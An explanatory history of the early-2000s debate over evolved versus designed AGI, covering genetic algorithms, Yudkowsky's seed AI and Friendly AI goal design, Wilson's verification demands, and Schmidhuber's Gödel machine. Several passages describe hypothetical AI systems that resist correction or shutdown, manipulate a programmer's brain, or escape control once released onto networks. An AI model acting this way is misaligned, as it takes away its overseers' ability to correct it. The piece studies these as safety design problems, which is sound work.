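# Emergent versus designed routes to artificial general intelligence: the debate of the early 2000s

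## What did "emergent" and "designed" AI mean around 2000?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle the full range of problems a human can, whereas a chess program handles only one. Around 2000 few AI researchers worked on AGI, and those who did disagreed about how to build it. Some favoured what can be called the emergent route, in which evolution, self-organisation, learning or imitation of the brain would produce a mind without its builders specifying how it worked. Others favoured the designed route, in which the builders would specify and understand the parts and goals of the architecture in advance.

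Around 2000, people drew the line between emergent and designed AI in various ways. Mitchell's textbook *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* (1996) contrasted "top-down" AI, in which scientists write the rules of intelligence by hand, with "bottom-up" AI, in which they write only very simple rules and hope that intelligence emerges when many of them interact. Mitchell reported that many AI researchers had come to think the rules of intelligence were too complex to write by hand. In *How to help create a singularity* (2001), an email to other enthusiasts, the AI entrepreneur Ben Goertzel distinguished logic-based AI from AI based on self-organisation and emergence, and thought it a mistake to ignore either.

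### Who was arguing, and where

Much of the argument took place on mailing lists. The oldest belonged to the Extropians, whom the forum post *a double feature on the extropians* describes as techno-optimist transhumanist libertarians. (Transhumanists want to use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology.) They included the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and a self-taught writer on AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky. In March 1999 Yudkowsky, then 19, started a list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to hasten the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes incomprehensibly fast. In its charter (Yudkowsky 1999, *LIST*), he promised to pool members' time, brains, influence and money. The first email on the SL4 list, short for "Shock Level Four", was sent on 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine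 Intelligence Research Institute*. There was also a list devoted to AGI.

On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2012. The mission on its tax form was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" is Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are benevolent and remain so as it improves itself. So SIAI originally aimed to build AGI. It later turned to the safety problems of advanced AI in general, though Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, could not date the change exactly.

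A few small companies were trying to build AGI too. Goertzel's Webmind Inc. had roughly 45 people in its AI divisions, according to *Digital Intuition* (Goertzel, Wang and colleagues), and was followed by a successor project, Novamente. Peter Voss was developing a system named a2i2. According to Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin began compiling a book of such projects in 2001, and it came out in 2006, the year around 40 researchers attended a first AGI workshop. Goertzel (2007) guessed that at least 50 of the 2,000 people at a mainstream AI conference would by then talk about human-level general intelligence, which he considered progress. Because the community was so small, a mailing-list post is good evidence of its writer's views but only weak evidence that others shared them.

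### Genetic algorithms, neural networks and reinforcement learning

A genetic algorithm is a program that keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, and breeds the best with random changes. John Holland invented the method in the 1960s. He wrote in *Genetic Algorithms* that the method is attractive because the programmer no longer has to specify in advance every feature of a problem and what to do about it. Researchers might instead "breed" programs that work "even when no person can fully understand their structure".

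Mitchell gives a toy example small enough to follow by hand. Each candidate is a string of eight bits, and the fitness function, the score by which the process decides which candidates survive, simply counts the ones. Four random strings make up the first generation:

| String | Bits | Score | Expected number of times chosen as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 00000110 | 2 | 0.67 |
| B | 11101110 | 6 | 2.00 |
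| C | 00100000 | 1 | 0.33 |
| D | 00110100 | 3 | 1.00 |

The scores total 12 and average 3. Selection works like a roulette wheel on which each string has a slice proportional to its score, so the last column is the score divided by the average. Suppose four spins pick B and D as the first pair of parents, then B and C as the second. By chance, A is not picked, even though it scored higher than C.

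Each pair then has a 70% chance of crossover, in which the parents swap everything after a randomly chosen point. B and D swap after the first bit and produce 10110100 and 01101110, which score 4 and 5. B and C do not cross, so their offspring are copies of them. Finally, each bit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of mutating, or flipping. Mitchell supposes two flips, many more than that rate would normally produce in 32 bits, and both turn a one into a zero. The new generation is 10110000, 01101110, 00100000 and 01101110, with scores of 3, 5, 1 and 5. The average has risen from 3 to 3.5, although the best string of the first generation is lost. Further rounds eventually produce a string of eight ones.

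In real uses the populations and the strings are larger, typically between 50 and 1,000, the process runs for 50 to 500 generations or more, and the programmer does not know the answer beforehand. Holland describes an experiment by Robert Axelrod and Stephanie Forrest with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They wrote a strategy as 64 bits, one for each possible history of the last three rounds, and used its average payoff as the score. They wanted to know whether evolution would find "tit for tat", a well-known strategy that cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. It did, and then it found a strategy that Axelrod and Forrest had not specified, which exploited opponents who would go on cooperating while it defected and fell back on tit for tat against the rest.

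Learning methods divide the work between builder and process in a similar way. An artificial neural network consists of many simple units, each of which passes on a signal when the signals reaching it are strong enough. Training strengthens some connections between units and weakens others until the network responds correctly to examples. The builder writes the rule for adjusting the connections but doesn't set most of them by hand. In reinforcement learning, the builder specifies a numerical reward instead of the behaviour, and the program tries actions and shifts towards those that bring the most reward on average.

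### The range of approaches

The most hands-off proposal was to evolve life in a computer and wait for intelligence. Pennachin and Goertzel describe one such system, Tom Ray's Tierra, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the introduction to their book. Tierra contained small programs written in a machine language of 32 instructions. It had no outside fitness function, so a program was fit if it managed to copy itself among the others. The programs became better at copying, and then the system settled into a stable state. A later version spread over a network produced simple multicellular creatures but got no further. Pennachin and Goertzel considered artificial life, as a way to AGI, still "a dream and a vision".

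Brains offered another model. Edelman (1993), in *Neural Darwinism*, argued that they too work by selection, in which variants arise first and the successful ones survive. As the brain grows, cells divide, migrate and die in ways that no code strictly programs, so every individual ends up with many differing clusters of neurons. Experience then strengthens the connections within and between clusters whose responses proved useful, although, as Edelman pointed out, nothing breeds in this process. Signals passing back and forth between the brain's many maps link the clusters that respond to the same object. *Tool Module*, a page from McGill University, gives part of the reasoning, which is that a genome of 30,000 to 100,000 genes cannot specify the wiring of all the brain's neurons when each makes thousands of connections. Francis Crick and others criticised the theory, and Edelman replied that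 they had misunderstood selection. An AI builder who sided with Edelman would have had reason to copy the process by which a brain forms, since on his account there is no wiring plan to copy.

Others wanted to copy the brain more directly. The extreme case is uploading, which means scanning a human brain and running it as software. Pennachin and Goertzel thought this was almost sure to work and, following the futurist Ray Kurzweil, plausible around 2030 to 2050. Stephen Grossberg was modelling brain regions one at a time, and Hugo de Garis hoped to evolve specialised neural circuits and combine them into a whole mind. Voss's a2i2 resembled biology only loosely. It ran several learning methods on one shared network of artificial neurons. Voss planned to develop it through stages modelled on apes and children, starting with a "virtual primate" whose environment was the Windows desktop.

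Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in the mid-1980s, was towards the designed end. Trained staff typed common-sense knowledge into it as statements in formal logic, and the team expected to need at least a million facts. Pennachin and Goertzel thought this was only a small part of the knowledge a mind needs. Cyc is top-down in Mitchell's sense, but her distinction is not quite the one that mattered later, because a store of hand-written facts does not determine what a mind using it would want. Yudkowsky's proposal did concern goals. He proposed a seed AI, which would start below human level and be built to understand and improve its own design. In the early 2000s it was still only a conceptual design.

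Some work fits neither description well. Marcus Hutter defined intelligence mathematically, as maximising a chosen quantity, and proved that a program called AIXItl would come close to the best possible result for any program up to a given length and running time. It gets there by searching through all such programs and running whichever scores best. The builder states the goal exactly and knows nothing about the program that ends up pursuing it. (The search is also hopelessly slow, so this was a result in theory only.)

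Most working projects mixed the two approaches. Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that evolutionary methods had "not spawned any ambitious AGI projects" of their own but formed part of several, including their project Novamente. Novamente had roughly two dozen cognitive processes, about a quarter of them logical. Goertzel explained in his 2001 email that Webmind used evolution-like methods to guess which of the countless possible compound ideas to try, because logical rules could evaluate a compound idea but couldn't help with the guessing.

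Advocates of designed AI also accepted some emergence. In *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?*, a post to SL4, Michael Wilson (2005), who was working on practical Friendly AI, tried to explain his own position and, more tentatively, SIAI's. He required that an AI's goals reliably stay within certain bounds as the system changes, and inside those bounds he was "happy to have all kinds of emergence". He also thought it "entirely possible" to build an AI by emergence, given enough brute force, neuroscience or luck, but a very bad idea to do so. In his account, the dispute was over how much a builder must know about a mind's goals before running it, which can't be settled by listing the techniques a system uses.

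### What people meant by "emergence"

The word itself caused trouble, because people used it for at least three different things.

In the mildest sense, behaviour is emergent if the builder did not specify it. In a newsgroup discussion, the philosopher David Chalmers (1990, *Thoughts on emergence*) suggested that a system shows emergence when people design it on certain principles and interesting properties arise that were not among their goals. One of his examples, borrowed from Douglas Hofstadter, is an operating system that starts to overload at around 35 users, though the number 35 appears nowhere in its design. With a conventional business program, "you only get out what you put in". Chalmers recognised that the definition depends on what one takes the goal to be. Human intelligence is emergent if evolution's "goal" is to copy genes, but not if it is to produce clever organisms. By this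 test, Mitchell's string of eight ones is not emergent, because the scoring rewards exactly that, but Axelrod and Forrest's bluffing strategy arguably is.

In 2005 Goertzel used the term differently. In the definition that Wilson quotes, an unpredictable emergent phenomenon is behaviour of a whole system that could in principle be predicted from its parts, but only by a computation too difficult to carry out in practice. This is close to what Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls weak emergence, where facts about the whole are unexpected but still deducible. His standard case is the cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Small patterns called gliders move across some of these grids. Few people would guess this from the rule, but anyone can work it out by applying the rule step by step. Goertzel added that emergence in his sense has little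 to do with randomness, since algorithms with and without a random element can both show it. Wilson agreed, but thought that the two tend to go together in practice.

In the strongest sense, a phenomenon is emergent if it cannot be deduced from the lower-level facts even in principle. Chalmers calls this strong emergence, and he knew of one clear case, consciousness. He listed neural networks and evolution among the examples where the surprising behaviour does follow from the low-level facts, however hard the deduction. On the AI lists, Richard Loosemore pushed towards the stronger sense. In posts collected as Loosemore (2006), in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, he argued that minds are complex systems, meaning that their overall regularities cannot be derived from their local rules. The difference between Goertzel's sense and Loosemore's is large for someone who wants to prove in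 advance what an AI's goals will do. If a prediction only takes too much computation, a simpler architecture or a faster computer might make it feasible, or the designer might need to predict only the goals. If the regularities cannot be derived at all, none of this helps, and the builder has to run the system to find out what it does.

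## How was a designed, safe AI supposed to work?

People who wanted to know an AI's goals in advance made this harder by envisioning a seed AI, which would repeatedly rewrite its own design. Even if they checked the program at launch, they would know little about the version running a year later. They had to explain both how a mind could improve itself and what would keep its goals stable as it did.

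### A mind that optimises itself

In September 1998 Robin Hanson asked on the Extropians' list why an isolated seed AI should find a long run of easy, large improvements to itself, when other things that grow in intelligence do not. Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Human AI to superhuman* that evolution optimises humans but does not get better at improving them as they get cleverer. A seed AI, he argued, would optimise itself, so every gain in its ability would also make it better at improving itself. He thought that even humans who took control of their own genes would be in a very different position from such an AI.

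He expected such an AI to develop in "sharp snaps and bottlenecks", because each gain in intelligence either makes enough further gains possible to keep the process going or does not. A chain reaction follows the same arithmetic. If each improvement makes possible another half its size, the total can never exceed twice the first improvement. If each makes possible another 10% larger, the fiftieth improvement is more than 100 times the size of the first.

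Hanson had given reasons to expect the first case. He argued that people try the big, easy improvements first, so the remaining problems get harder as ability grows. Such improvements are also rare, and most growth comes from many small ones. Finally, the whole world economy improves together, rather than a single creature improving itself. Yudkowsky answered that evolution and AI research had both moved by breakthroughs, such as the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons, and that feedback would make the jumps sharper. But the contrast between A, B and C establishes only that a seed AI would have feedback, not that the feedback would be strong enough. His main reason for thinking it would be was "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work", and he added that he was not certain.

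Four years later, Yudkowsky (2002) was more careful. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a chapter for Goertzel and Pennachin's book, he distinguished weak from strong self-improvement. Human culture improves itself weakly, because knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge but the brains doing the work have stayed roughly the same. In strong self-improvement, the improver gets better too. He warned that self-improvement was "not a cheap way to achieve AI" and that nobody could infer exponential growth in the early stages, since the AI would start out very weak and its programmers would do nearly all the work.

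He described how an AI might come to understand its own code in stages. At first it could do no more than an optimising compiler, which makes a program run faster without changing what the program does. Next it would understand what pieces of code are for, and see, for instance, what two ways of storing the same list have in common. He thought this was already beyond the AI of 2002. Later it could connect its code to simple measures of usefulness, and so invent and test new algorithms. Finally it would understand how its parts together produce intelligence, and could add a new kind of part, though even then its inventions might be worse than those of its programmers.

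### Five levels, and who supplies each

All this requires a mind that already has some intelligence. Yudkowsky thought AI researchers had failed to produce one because they kept looking for a single principle behind intelligence, a habit he called "physics envy". He proposed a system of many specialised parts arranged in five levels, with each level built on the one below.

| Level | What it contains | Where it comes from |
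|---|---|---|
| Code | Programs and data structures | Programmers write it |
| Sensory modalities | Systems like sight, which pick out features such as edges and textures | Programmers can write much of it directly |
| Concepts | Reusable patterns such as "red" or "light bulb" | The AI learns them from experience |
| Thoughts | Temporary combinations of concepts, like a sentence | The AI assembles them as it needs them |
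| Deliberation | Sequences of thoughts that explain, predict, plan or design | It arises from the thoughts |

To show how the levels work together, he asked readers to picture a triangular light bulb. He saw a glass pyramid with smoothed edges. His mind had to choose the shape of "triangular" and ignore its other features, turn a flat figure into a solid one, and round off the edges because sharp glass cuts. This took less than a second, and he was aware of almost none of it. A program that stores "light bulb" only as a label linked to other labels has nothing inside the concept to adjust.

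Another of Yudkowsky's examples shows what goes wrong when a builder skips a level. In it, researchers who do not know how a computer adds try to type in every fact of addition one by one. For pairs of 32-bit numbers, they would need about 18 billion billion entries. They might then conclude that addition requires endless common sense, when they lack only the short procedure underneath. Yudkowsky had in mind projects that store knowledge as a web of labels, and he admitted that the comparison was partly unfair to them.

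Even the leading advocate of designed AI wanted it to learn a great deal. In the chapter, he called confusing what programmers can build in with what the system must learn the second-worst error in AI. Programmers should build edge detection into a visual system, but the system should learn about butterflies by seeing them. If an AI needed some supplied concepts to get started, it should replace them with its own as soon as possible. He also wanted deliberation to emerge from the level of thoughts, because a mind that follows fixed routines cannot change course when it meets a contradiction. The builder would understand the machinery in advance, especially the parts that handle goals, but most of the finished mind's knowledge would come from experience, as it does on the emergent route.

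### Why a designer might beat evolution

Evolution had produced the only general intelligence anyone knew of, so the designers needed a reason to think they could do better. Yudkowsky began with a hypothetical species in which five separate genes produce the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve of an eye. Each gene occurs in 20% of individuals, independently of the others. The chance that an individual has all five is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. About three-quarters of the population have at most one of the five parts.

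If a lens is useless without the other four parts of an eye, the lens gene helps only 1 in 625 of the individuals that carry it, and natural selection hardly favours it. If the other four genes had already spread to 99% of the population, it would help 96% of its carriers. A gene that depends on others can therefore spread only once those others are common, and they must have become common because they were useful for some other reason. So evolution needs a path of small steps, each of which is useful immediately. Real eyes are not improbable, because a patch of light-sensitive cells is useful by itself and later parts can improve on it.

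General intelligence has many interdependent parts. On Yudkowsky's account, our ancestors acquired them one at a time for other purposes, until there were enough for evolution to "stumble across" the combination. A human designer can plan for the combination from the start, build a part now because a later part will need it, and change several parts at once, as human planners routinely do. Yudkowsky uses the genetic code to show that evolution cannot make such coordinated changes. The code has 64 three-letter "words" but uses them for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so several words mean the same thing. Giving a spare word a new meaning would allow new kinds of protein, but it would also wreck existing proteins throughout the organism unless millions of other changes happened at the same moment.

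He therefore expected AI to develop in the opposite order to humans. Our ancestors had very complex brains long before they had general intelligence. A designed AI could start with crude versions of all the necessary parts, designed to fit together, and become complex afterwards. Whatever intelligence the crude version had would help with the rest of the work.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, his book-length proposal for a benevolent AI, Yudkowsky (2001) illustrated the advantage of design with an example. Suppose a self-improving AI has 1,000 units of computing power and needs 10 to test a change to itself. It can use 990 units to think about a single change, use 90 to think about each of ten changes, or test 100 blind mutations without thinking about any of them. Natural evolution can only do the last. Yudkowsky guessed that a mature AI would use blind mutation only for very small components,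 such as a routine for sorting a list.

That was a guess, and he conceded that millions or billions of blind trials can sometimes beat a few dozen rounds of human design. In the 2002 chapter he also wrote that evolution had probably put far more design effort into the simpler levels of the mind than a programming team could. His argument gives good reason to think that a designer gets more out of each step, but the eye example doesn't show whether a small team could take enough steps.

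### Goals that the programmers can correct

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky planned for what he considered the worst case, in which an AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in weeks or hours while redesigning its own mind, and nobody could switch it off. He thought a list of rules would not be enough because programmers would certainly make mistakes in it, so he wanted an AI that would help them find and fix those mistakes. The new problem, in his view, was to build an AI that would *want* to learn what is Friendly. Getting it to learn this, or to decide a particular case correctly, seemed to him much like other problems in AI.

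He started by making Friendliness the only goal the AI would value for its own sake. Everything else, including self-improvement, would be desirable only because the AI predicted that it would lead to more Friendliness. Friendliness would never have to overrule another goal, because an activity would stop being desirable once the AI found that it no longer served Friendliness.

An AI with one or more fixed goals has a reason to resist correction. Suppose it has three goals and its programmers want to delete the third. If it lets them, its future self will pursue only the other two, so stopping them is better by the goals it has now. The AI doesn't need a survival instinct or resentment to reach this conclusion.

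Yudkowsky made up a story to show why the obvious remedy of adding a higher goal, to keep the programmers satisfied, fails. In the story, a programmer tells an AI to love its mother and father, and it prepares to turn the universe into copies of them. The programmer then gives the AI the higher goal of making the programmer satisfied with its goals. The AI proposes to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction.

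His own solution was for the AI to treat its goals as hypotheses. "Friendliness" would refer to something outside the AI, about which the programmers know more than it does, and the AI's current description of Friendliness would be only its best estimate. He called this "external reference semantics". He worked through an example with invented numbers, in which the AI is 90% sure that some action is Friendly. It expects the programmers usually to object if the action is not, and almost never to object by mistake. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, this gives:

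| | Programmers call it Friendly | Programmers call it unFriendly | Programmers say nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 | 90,000 |
| It is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 | 10,000 |

If the programmers call the action unFriendly, the AI knows it is in one of the 9,009 worlds in that column. The programmers are right in 9,000 of them, so the AI's belief that the action is unFriendly rises from 10% to 99.9%. If the programmers say nothing, its belief that the action is Friendly rises from 90% to about 95%.

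The same uncertainty gives the AI a reason to keep listening to its programmers. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being correct. The plan then has an 81% chance of fitting both the description and Friendliness itself. If the AI shut the programmers out, it would lose its best chance of finding errors in the description, and it would expect to do worse by its own standard.

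This is an elegant answer to the problem of the three goals, but it depends on the AI treating the programmers' words as evidence about something else. Yudkowsky recognized that a system could instead have numbers attached to its goals that go up or down when certain events occur, and that the AI might simply learn to bring about those events. "Calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one", he wrote. The design is also circular, because the AI believes that its programmers are reliable largely because they said so. He considered the circularity real but harmless as long as the programmers were in fact reliable, and concluded that they must never lie to the AI or exaggerate. If the AI had independent grounds for a 0.2% suspicion that they were deluded, nothing they said could raise its confidence in them above 99.8%. If it caught them in a lie about something basic,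 it might reject almost everything they had taught it.

### Learning the reasons behind the judgements

Programmers cannot give an AI a ruling on every case, and some of their rulings will be wrong. Yudkowsky therefore wanted to give the AI "the philosophies themselves" as well as the conclusions people draw from them. He used "shapers" to mean whatever produces a person's moral conclusions, from explicit principles to habits of thought.

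Suppose someone proposes that requests from people whose surnames begin with P should count for half. Most people would reject this at once and, if pressed, would say that people are morally equal. That principle rests on a more general habit of requiring a relevant difference before treating anyone differently. An AI that had learned these reasons, and not just the verdict about P, could work out that the same answer applies to surnames beginning with Q.

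Knowing the programmers' reasons would also let the AI correct their mistakes. Elsewhere in the book, Yudkowsky imagines a world where two parties fight over which side of the road to drive on, though both ultimately want fewer accidents. Suppose the programmers belong to the party that favors the left, and are wrong about the accident figures. If the AI knew they wanted fewer accidents, it could keep that goal, check the figures and send cars to the right, instead of just following their instruction to send cars to the left.

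Yudkowsky proposed that when programmers couldn't fully explain a judgement, they should mark it as an "anchor", so that the AI would know there were probably reasons nobody had stated. If the programmers' argument against an action turned out to be bad, the AI would still treat the action as probably wrong and look for the missing reason, if necessary by questioning the programmers.

The last part of the scheme, "causal validity semantics", dealt with mistakes in the AI's own design. Someone typing "friendly" who finds a stray q after "fr" deletes it, because it was not part of the plan. The AI was likewise to see itself as the result of a plan, and to treat programming errors, hardware faults and bad design decisions as departures from that plan. It would work out what its programmers had been trying to make and rewrite itself to match. If later researchers found a better theory of Friendliness,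 the AI should be willing to adopt it, even if that meant giving up causal validity semantics.

This rested on a rule that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause. But the causes of any AI go back through its programmers to evolution and the Big Bang, and at some point in that history nothing could be valid or invalid. Yudkowsky called the rule powerful but "fundamentally flawed", and said he was "still slightly shaky" on how to repair it. His provisional answer was that the AI would judge each of its principles by all of them together, much as a thoughtful person revises their own views. He hoped this would lead AIs taught by different people to nearly the same morality, based on what almost all humans share. But an AI that revised its principles this way might also arrive at ones its makers would hate, and he gave no proof that it would not.

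### Bounded goals and rational parts

By 2005 the aim had become narrower and more technical. Wilson separated the question of what goals an AI should have from how to ensure that it keeps them. He was "quite skeptical" of Yudkowsky's ideas about the goals themselves, but supported him on ensuring that an AI keeps them, which Wilson called structural verification. Wilson's SL4 post set out what this would require.

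Wilson's basic requirement was that the AI's goals stay within bounds. This is much less demanding than predicting the AI's behaviour, which he agreed would be impossible. An engineer can know that a thermostat will keep a room near 73°F without knowing when the heating will come on, and Wilson wanted the same kind of knowledge about a mind that rewrites itself.

He did not think a good chance of staying within them was enough. He thought that a goal system without strong constraints would change unpredictably, and that people who feel sure something will work, but have no technical argument for it, are usually wrong. The risk also accumulates over repeated rewrites. If each rewrite has a 99% chance of leaving the goals intact, they have only a 37% chance of surviving 100 independent rewrites. Raising that chance to 99% would require each rewrite to be 99.99% safe.

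Wilson sought reliability by making every component "consistently rational", meaning roughly that it would always handle uncertainty by the rules of probability, as the AI does in the table of programmers' remarks. He argued that joining rational components in a rational framework produces a rational whole. A builder could then check the components and the rules for joining them, instead of having to foresee everything the whole might do.

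Wilson also required the structure to be "causally clean", a term he did not explain in the post. *Creating Friendly AI* uses a similar phrase, "cleanly causal", for a goal system that contains only decisions, top-level goals and beliefs. A lesser goal in such a system is only a belief that one event leads to another. If Wilson meant something similar, he wanted to exclude any drive that does not derive from the top-level goals.

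These requirements ruled out most of the powerful methods he knew, including improved genetic algorithms and neural networks that change their own wiring, because such methods do not reliably stay within constraints. At first he thought no practical design could work without them. After some research he believed he had found replacements that were as good or better, but he declined to defend this as "anything more than a personal opinion".

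### The Gödel machine

The strictest demand for proof came from outside SIAI. In *Goedel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a machine that can rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

It starts with some ordinary problem-solving program, which need not be a good one. *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007) lists what else the original software contains. There are axioms, or formal statements, that describe the hardware, the software itself and whatever is known about the environment. There is a utility function, a formula for what the machine should maximise, which the user chooses. And there is a proof searcher. While the problem-solver works, the searcher tries out one small program after another. As *The New AI* explains, these can read any part of the machine but can write only to a reserved area. In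 that area they put together a candidate for the new software and a proof about it. The machine makes the switch when it has proved that

*expected utility of switching now > expected utility of carrying on as before.*

"Carrying on as before" includes continuing to look for a better rewrite, so the proof has to show both that the change is an improvement and that waiting for another would not be better. According to *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), this means the machine cannot get stuck at a local maximum, a design that no small change improves although a very different design would be better. Evolution gets stuck at local maxima because it needs every step to be an improvement, whereas a Gödel machine could in principle change everything at once.

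The guarantee is limited to what the machine can prove from its axioms. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, so the machine will miss some changes that would have helped. Schmidhuber was not worried, arguing that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either". That argument seems hasty, because programmers improve software every day by trying a change and measuring the result, and they rarely prove beforehand that it will help.

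For safety, the utility function matters more. The theorem would hold whether that function rewarded curing disease or covering the planet in factories. The machine also uses its current utility function to judge any proposal to change it. Unless the user has found a way to write openness to correction into the function, the machine has a reason to resist changes, just as Yudkowsky's AI with three goals has a reason to stop anyone from deleting one. *Creating Friendly AI* was about choosing and repairing the goal, but it contained nothing as exact as Schmidhuber's account of how a machine could keep improving at one.

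### What existed, and what was still a promise

None of these proposals came with a working system. Yudkowsky stressed in 2002 that his account of seed AI "assumes that the problem of building a general intelligence is solvable". He thought it probably was, since 750 megabytes of DNA are enough to specify a human brain and he knew of no reason why a human design could not match them. He used five levels to describe the kinds of parts a mind needs, and insisted that five levels would not be enough unless they were the right ones. For concepts alone, a builder had to explain how a concept applies to an image, how to store it so that it can combine with others, and how to learn it from experience in a reasonable time. He expected these difficulties to multiply when someone tried to solve them together.

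The goal architecture was even less settled. In *Creating Friendly AI* he called his central conclusion, that an AI built this way could handle any moral problem a human could, "very tentative" and dated it to April 2001. He expected to trust it more in a year or two, when people were building research systems. He also considered checking on an AI during its development with a "flight recorder", which would log everything so exactly that investigators could replay the AI's whole history and look for faults. But replaying it would take as much computing power as the AI had used in its entire life, and he doubted that SIAI could afford a recorder at the start.

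In 2005 Wilson wrote that a verifiable AI was probably possible in principle, given unlimited computing power. Whether any practical design could meet the requirements was still "the critical question". He was working on that question himself and knew of nobody else who was. He had an unfinished demonstration and wished he had more resources for it. Neither Yudkowsky nor SIAI had done much on practicality, and Wilson wished that Yudkowsky would publish more. He defended the order of work, arguing that people should find out how to build something in principle before they try to build it in practice.

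The Gödel machine was the most completely specified design, but it too remained unbuilt. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2013 paper on a rival approach, reported that there was still no implementation and identified the proof searcher as the biggest obstacle. Unless the programmer supplies very powerful axioms, which takes "tremendous foresight", the search for useful rewrites probably requires too much computation to be practical. The rival system used a selectionist method instead of such proofs. It tried changes, used experience to eliminate those that performed badly, and kept the best available.

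Wilson wrote that if verification proved impossible, developers should go ahead with the best probabilistic methods they had, or perhaps find ways to enhance human intelligence first. But he did not want anyone to give up on verification before trying hard, and suspected that many people dismissed it so that they could get on with the "fun stuff" of designing AGI.

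## Why did some critics expect evolved AI to come first?

Eugen Leitl, who posted to the Extropians' list, doubted that anyone could design an AGI, safe or not. In *Singularity?*, Leitl (1999) wrote that "human-coded AI will never become relevant". He thought people could not write a mind themselves but could set up the conditions for one to emerge.

Leitl was answering Billy Brown, another member of the list. Brown expected AI to advance slowly if intelligence depended on data structures too opaque for people to understand, which would give enhanced humans a good chance of staying in charge. If comprehensible programming was enough, he expected AI to improve itself too fast for humans to keep up. He thought the slow scenario somewhat more likely. Leitl did not think opacity would slow AI down, because evolution had produced thinking beings without any understanding of how they worked. He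 also thought that enhancing humans significantly would require uploading, which was much harder than breeding an AI. He therefore expected evolved AI to arrive before hand-written AI, and quite possibly before uploads too.

### The two routes Leitl thought open

In September 2000 Leitl made the point with a programmer's joke. He pretended to use the standard command for building a program to build "SI", for superintelligence, and got an error message because there was no rule for making one. In the same post, *Why would AI want to be friendly?*, he wrote that he could see only two routes to robust AI. Researchers could copy biology by reproducing brain development in a machine, or they could use evolutionary algorithms to breed a program that made the best possible use of particular hardware.

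A month later, in *Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, he explained what each would involve. To copy biology, researchers would have to image nervous systems in minute detail, record living neurons with dyes and electrodes, and fit everything into a simulation. This is hard because the brain has no clean division between hardware and software. The tissue that does the computing also rewires itself over seconds, hours and days, through many chemicals and genes.

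People who preferred artificial life considered the brain too complicated to figure out. They also thought that understanding it would be of limited use, since computers have different constraints from neurons. They would start with a system that could already process information, adjust it by evolution, and hope, in Leitl's words, that they "haven't pulled a dud".

Leitl's own recipe drew on both. Each creature would have sensory inputs, motor outputs, and an expandable network of simple interacting units between them. The genome would contain rules for forming connections and changing them later, not a list of the connections, so evolution would have far fewer bits to search through. Animals develop in a similar way, and are born with much of their wiring already suited to what they have to do. The rules for mutating the genome would evolve too. Leitl called the recipe preliminary and expected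 to revise it several times.

### Evolution has done it before

Leitl's best evidence that evolution could produce open-ended intelligence was that it had already produced the human mind. Leitl said anyone who doubted this should "look into the mirror".

That May, he had given a more general version of the argument in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, a post about Yudkowsky's design for a seed AI. He called a method for producing methods a "metamethod", and argued that evolution, applied to descriptions of algorithms, was the only all-purpose metamethod that anyone knew how to program and the only one known to work. He added that evolution need not be cleverer than its products, since the simple process of mutation and selection had produced humans, who are more complex than it is.

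The existence of humans shows that evolution can produce intelligence on a planetary scale over a few billion years, but not that it is the quickest method for people who can reason about the problem and use computers. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Nick Bostrom concluded from the same fact that the software problem must be soluble. He suggested that one way to solve it was to find out how the brain works and copy it.

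Yudkowsky had already disputed the value of evolution in 1998, when he and Leitl argued about what the world would be like after the Singularity. He took Leitl to believe that evolution is nearly always the best way to create something robust and efficient. Yudkowsky himself thought it was the best way to do something "without intelligence". He described it as a moderately intelligent way of using blind search, and expected superintelligent minds to "walk all over" it.

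In his post of May 2000, Leitl conceded part of this by describing intelligence as another metamethod, one that evolution had produced. But he thought *human* intelligence wasn't good enough to write a mind. "Unfortunately, we're too stupid to make a clean design", he wrote in May 2001, and he suspected a built-in limit of the kind Gödel found in formal systems. In *Keeping AI at bay*, Damien Sullivan (2001) replied that people might be too stupid at the moment, but that he wouldn't assume the limit was permanent until they knew much more about the brain. He added that no one could design a Pentium processor unaided either, but "fortunately we're aided".

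Neither Leitl nor Sullivan could settle this. Leitl gave no argument for a Gödel-like limit, and Sullivan's only examples were machines far simpler than a mind.

### What the software industry seemed to show

Leitl's second piece of evidence was the software industry. Its progress was nothing like steady exponential growth, and he saw no sign that it was getting closer to writing a mind.

In another post to the *Keeping AI at bay* thread, Leitl turned this into a prediction about timing. He argued that hardware was improving much faster than human programmers were, so more and more of its capacity went to waste. He pictured fast, well-connected computers all over the world running "buggy, bloated" code. If somebody then found an evolutionary method that used this hardware much better, bred an AI with it and released the AI onto the network, people would very soon lose control.

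He expected AI before uploads for the same reason. An uploaded brain would run as a simulation of neurons, with many layers of software between it and the hardware. An AI evolved on the hardware would fit it closely and run many orders of magnitude more efficiently.

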